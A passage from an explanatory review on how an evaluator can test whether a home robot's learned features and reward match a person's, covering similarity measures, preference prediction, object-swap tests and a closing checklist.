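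Sucholutsky and colleagues list several ways to estimate HSIC, which can give quite different results, so naming the measure may not be specific enough. The CKA column above uses the original estimator, which is biased. An unbiased alternative can't be used for this example because it divides by the number of states minus three, which is zero here. Sucholutsky and colleagues recommend using several measures and checking whether the conclusion holds for all of them.

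They also warn that all these measures tend to give more weight to large differences in a representation than to small ones. A network might represent whether the cup is full by changing one number by only 0.01, yet still rely heavily on that number. An evaluator who looks only at overall similarity could miss an error in that number.

### Checks an evaluator can run

#### Predicting the person's labels

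The closest practical substitute for the formal measure is to ask the person about some states and test whether a simple model can predict her answers from the robot's features. Here too, asking for comparisons, such as which of two positions is closer to the laptop, is better than asking for ratings.

The evaluator should report the result for each feature separately, because a single average can hide features that match poorly. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) compared image networks' choices of the odd one out among three images with people's choices. Concepts related to food and animals were easy to recover from the networks, but concepts related to sports or royalty were not. Among networks trained on the same standard image collection, larger ones classified its images more accurately but did not consistently match people's similarity judgements better. Good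 performance on a task is therefore not enough to show that a network has the right features.

People also make mistakes, which limits how often any robot can match their answers. Suppose a person answers the same questions twice and agrees with herself 82% of the time. If her mistakes are independent and equally likely each time, about 10% of her answers are wrong, so even a robot with perfect features would match only about 90% of them.

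This check can't find a feature that nobody thought to ask about. It can also give a good result for a feature that the robot represents but doesn't use. For example, an evaluator might be able to read closeness to a laptop from a network whose reward doesn't depend on it.

#### Predicting new choices

The evaluator can also ask the person to choose between new pairs of paths and count how often the learned reward predicts her choice. She doesn't have to name any features. Dennler and colleagues used people's rankings to test their features for robot signals against four criteria that closely match the review's requirements: whether the features contained the information needed to learn people's preferences, how few interactions this took, how few dimensions it took, and whether the features had properties that suit explanation methods. They chose signals partly because people's preferences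 about them vary, so the researchers didn't have to tell participants what to want.

A high average can again be misleading. If only five of 100 test pairs involve a phone, a robot without a phone feature can get all five wrong and still score 95%. The failures in Tien and colleagues' experiments also occurred despite high accuracy on new comparisons.

A harder test covers only the paths the robot ranks highest. Merker and colleagues ran this test in simulation using the true reward. In a home, where the true reward is unknown, the person could judge the robot's top ten paths instead. The set should include some strange paths, since a flawed reward may give high scores to behaviour that nobody would demonstrate.

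The evaluator can also change the person's priorities, much as *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) tests calibrated features on new rewards. For the coffee robot, someone could pretend the old laptop is new and give a few new comparisons. If the robot can't learn from them to take more care around the laptop, its laptop feature may be missing or poor, even if the robot predicted her earlier choices well.

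#### Moving and replacing objects

If the laptop starts on the left side of the table, moving it to the right will show whether the robot has learned to avoid the laptop or just that side. The evaluator should also remove the laptop, replace it with a phone, and move objects that shouldn't matter. Changing one thing at a time makes the result easier to interpret, which is also why Ngui and colleagues keep the robot's motion fixed while a person edits the scene. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* includes this kind of check in its sequences of five scenes with changing objects.

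The choice of layouts matters more than their number. Sucholutsky and colleagues suggest looking for test cases where two explanations disagree most. For example, if the laptop and a vase have always stood together, the most useful layout puts them at opposite ends of the table. Random layouts give weaker assurance than they may seem to. A robot that succeeds on all 20 random layouts tested could still fail on up to about 14% of such layouts, at 95% confidence.

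Passing the test doesn't prove that the representations match. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023), an earlier version of the same paper, compares this to two sorting algorithms that work differently but produce the same list. A failure is also ambiguous, because a robot with matching features can still behave wrongly if its weights or path planning are at fault.

#### Showing the person what the robot learned

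The last check is to let the person look for mistakes herself. The robot could colour a map of the table by laptop closeness, or label photographs with its estimates of her features. Bobu and Peng suggest that it could also show a simulated demonstration or describe its intended behaviour in words before it does the task. Since the person knows what she wants, she doesn't have to work out, as the robot does, whether a push was careless or reflects a missing feature.

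But she can judge only what the display includes. A flat map of the table doesn't show that the feature is wrong when the arm is high up, and a map of closeness to the laptop gives her no reason to think of the phone. If the robot uses an embedding, the display also depends on the function that translates it into her features. An error in that function can make good features look bad, or hide a fault in states she didn't label.

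### A checklist for an evaluator

1. Before testing, write down with the person which distinctions matter and what harm could follow if the robot missed each one.
2. Choose test states that played no part in the teaching. Separate objects that usually stand together, and include extra states in which a mistake would be costly.
3. Test each feature separately, and report its largest error as well as its average.
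4. Ask the person some questions twice to find out how accurate the robot could be at best.
5. Test the reward on new choices, on the paths it scores highest, and on changed priorities.
6. Move, replace and remove objects one at a time, after writing down which changes should affect the robot's path.
7. Show the person what the robot has learned, and ask what is missing as well as what is wrong.
8. Repeat the relevant tests whenever someone edits the features, and use situational confidence as a running check between tests.
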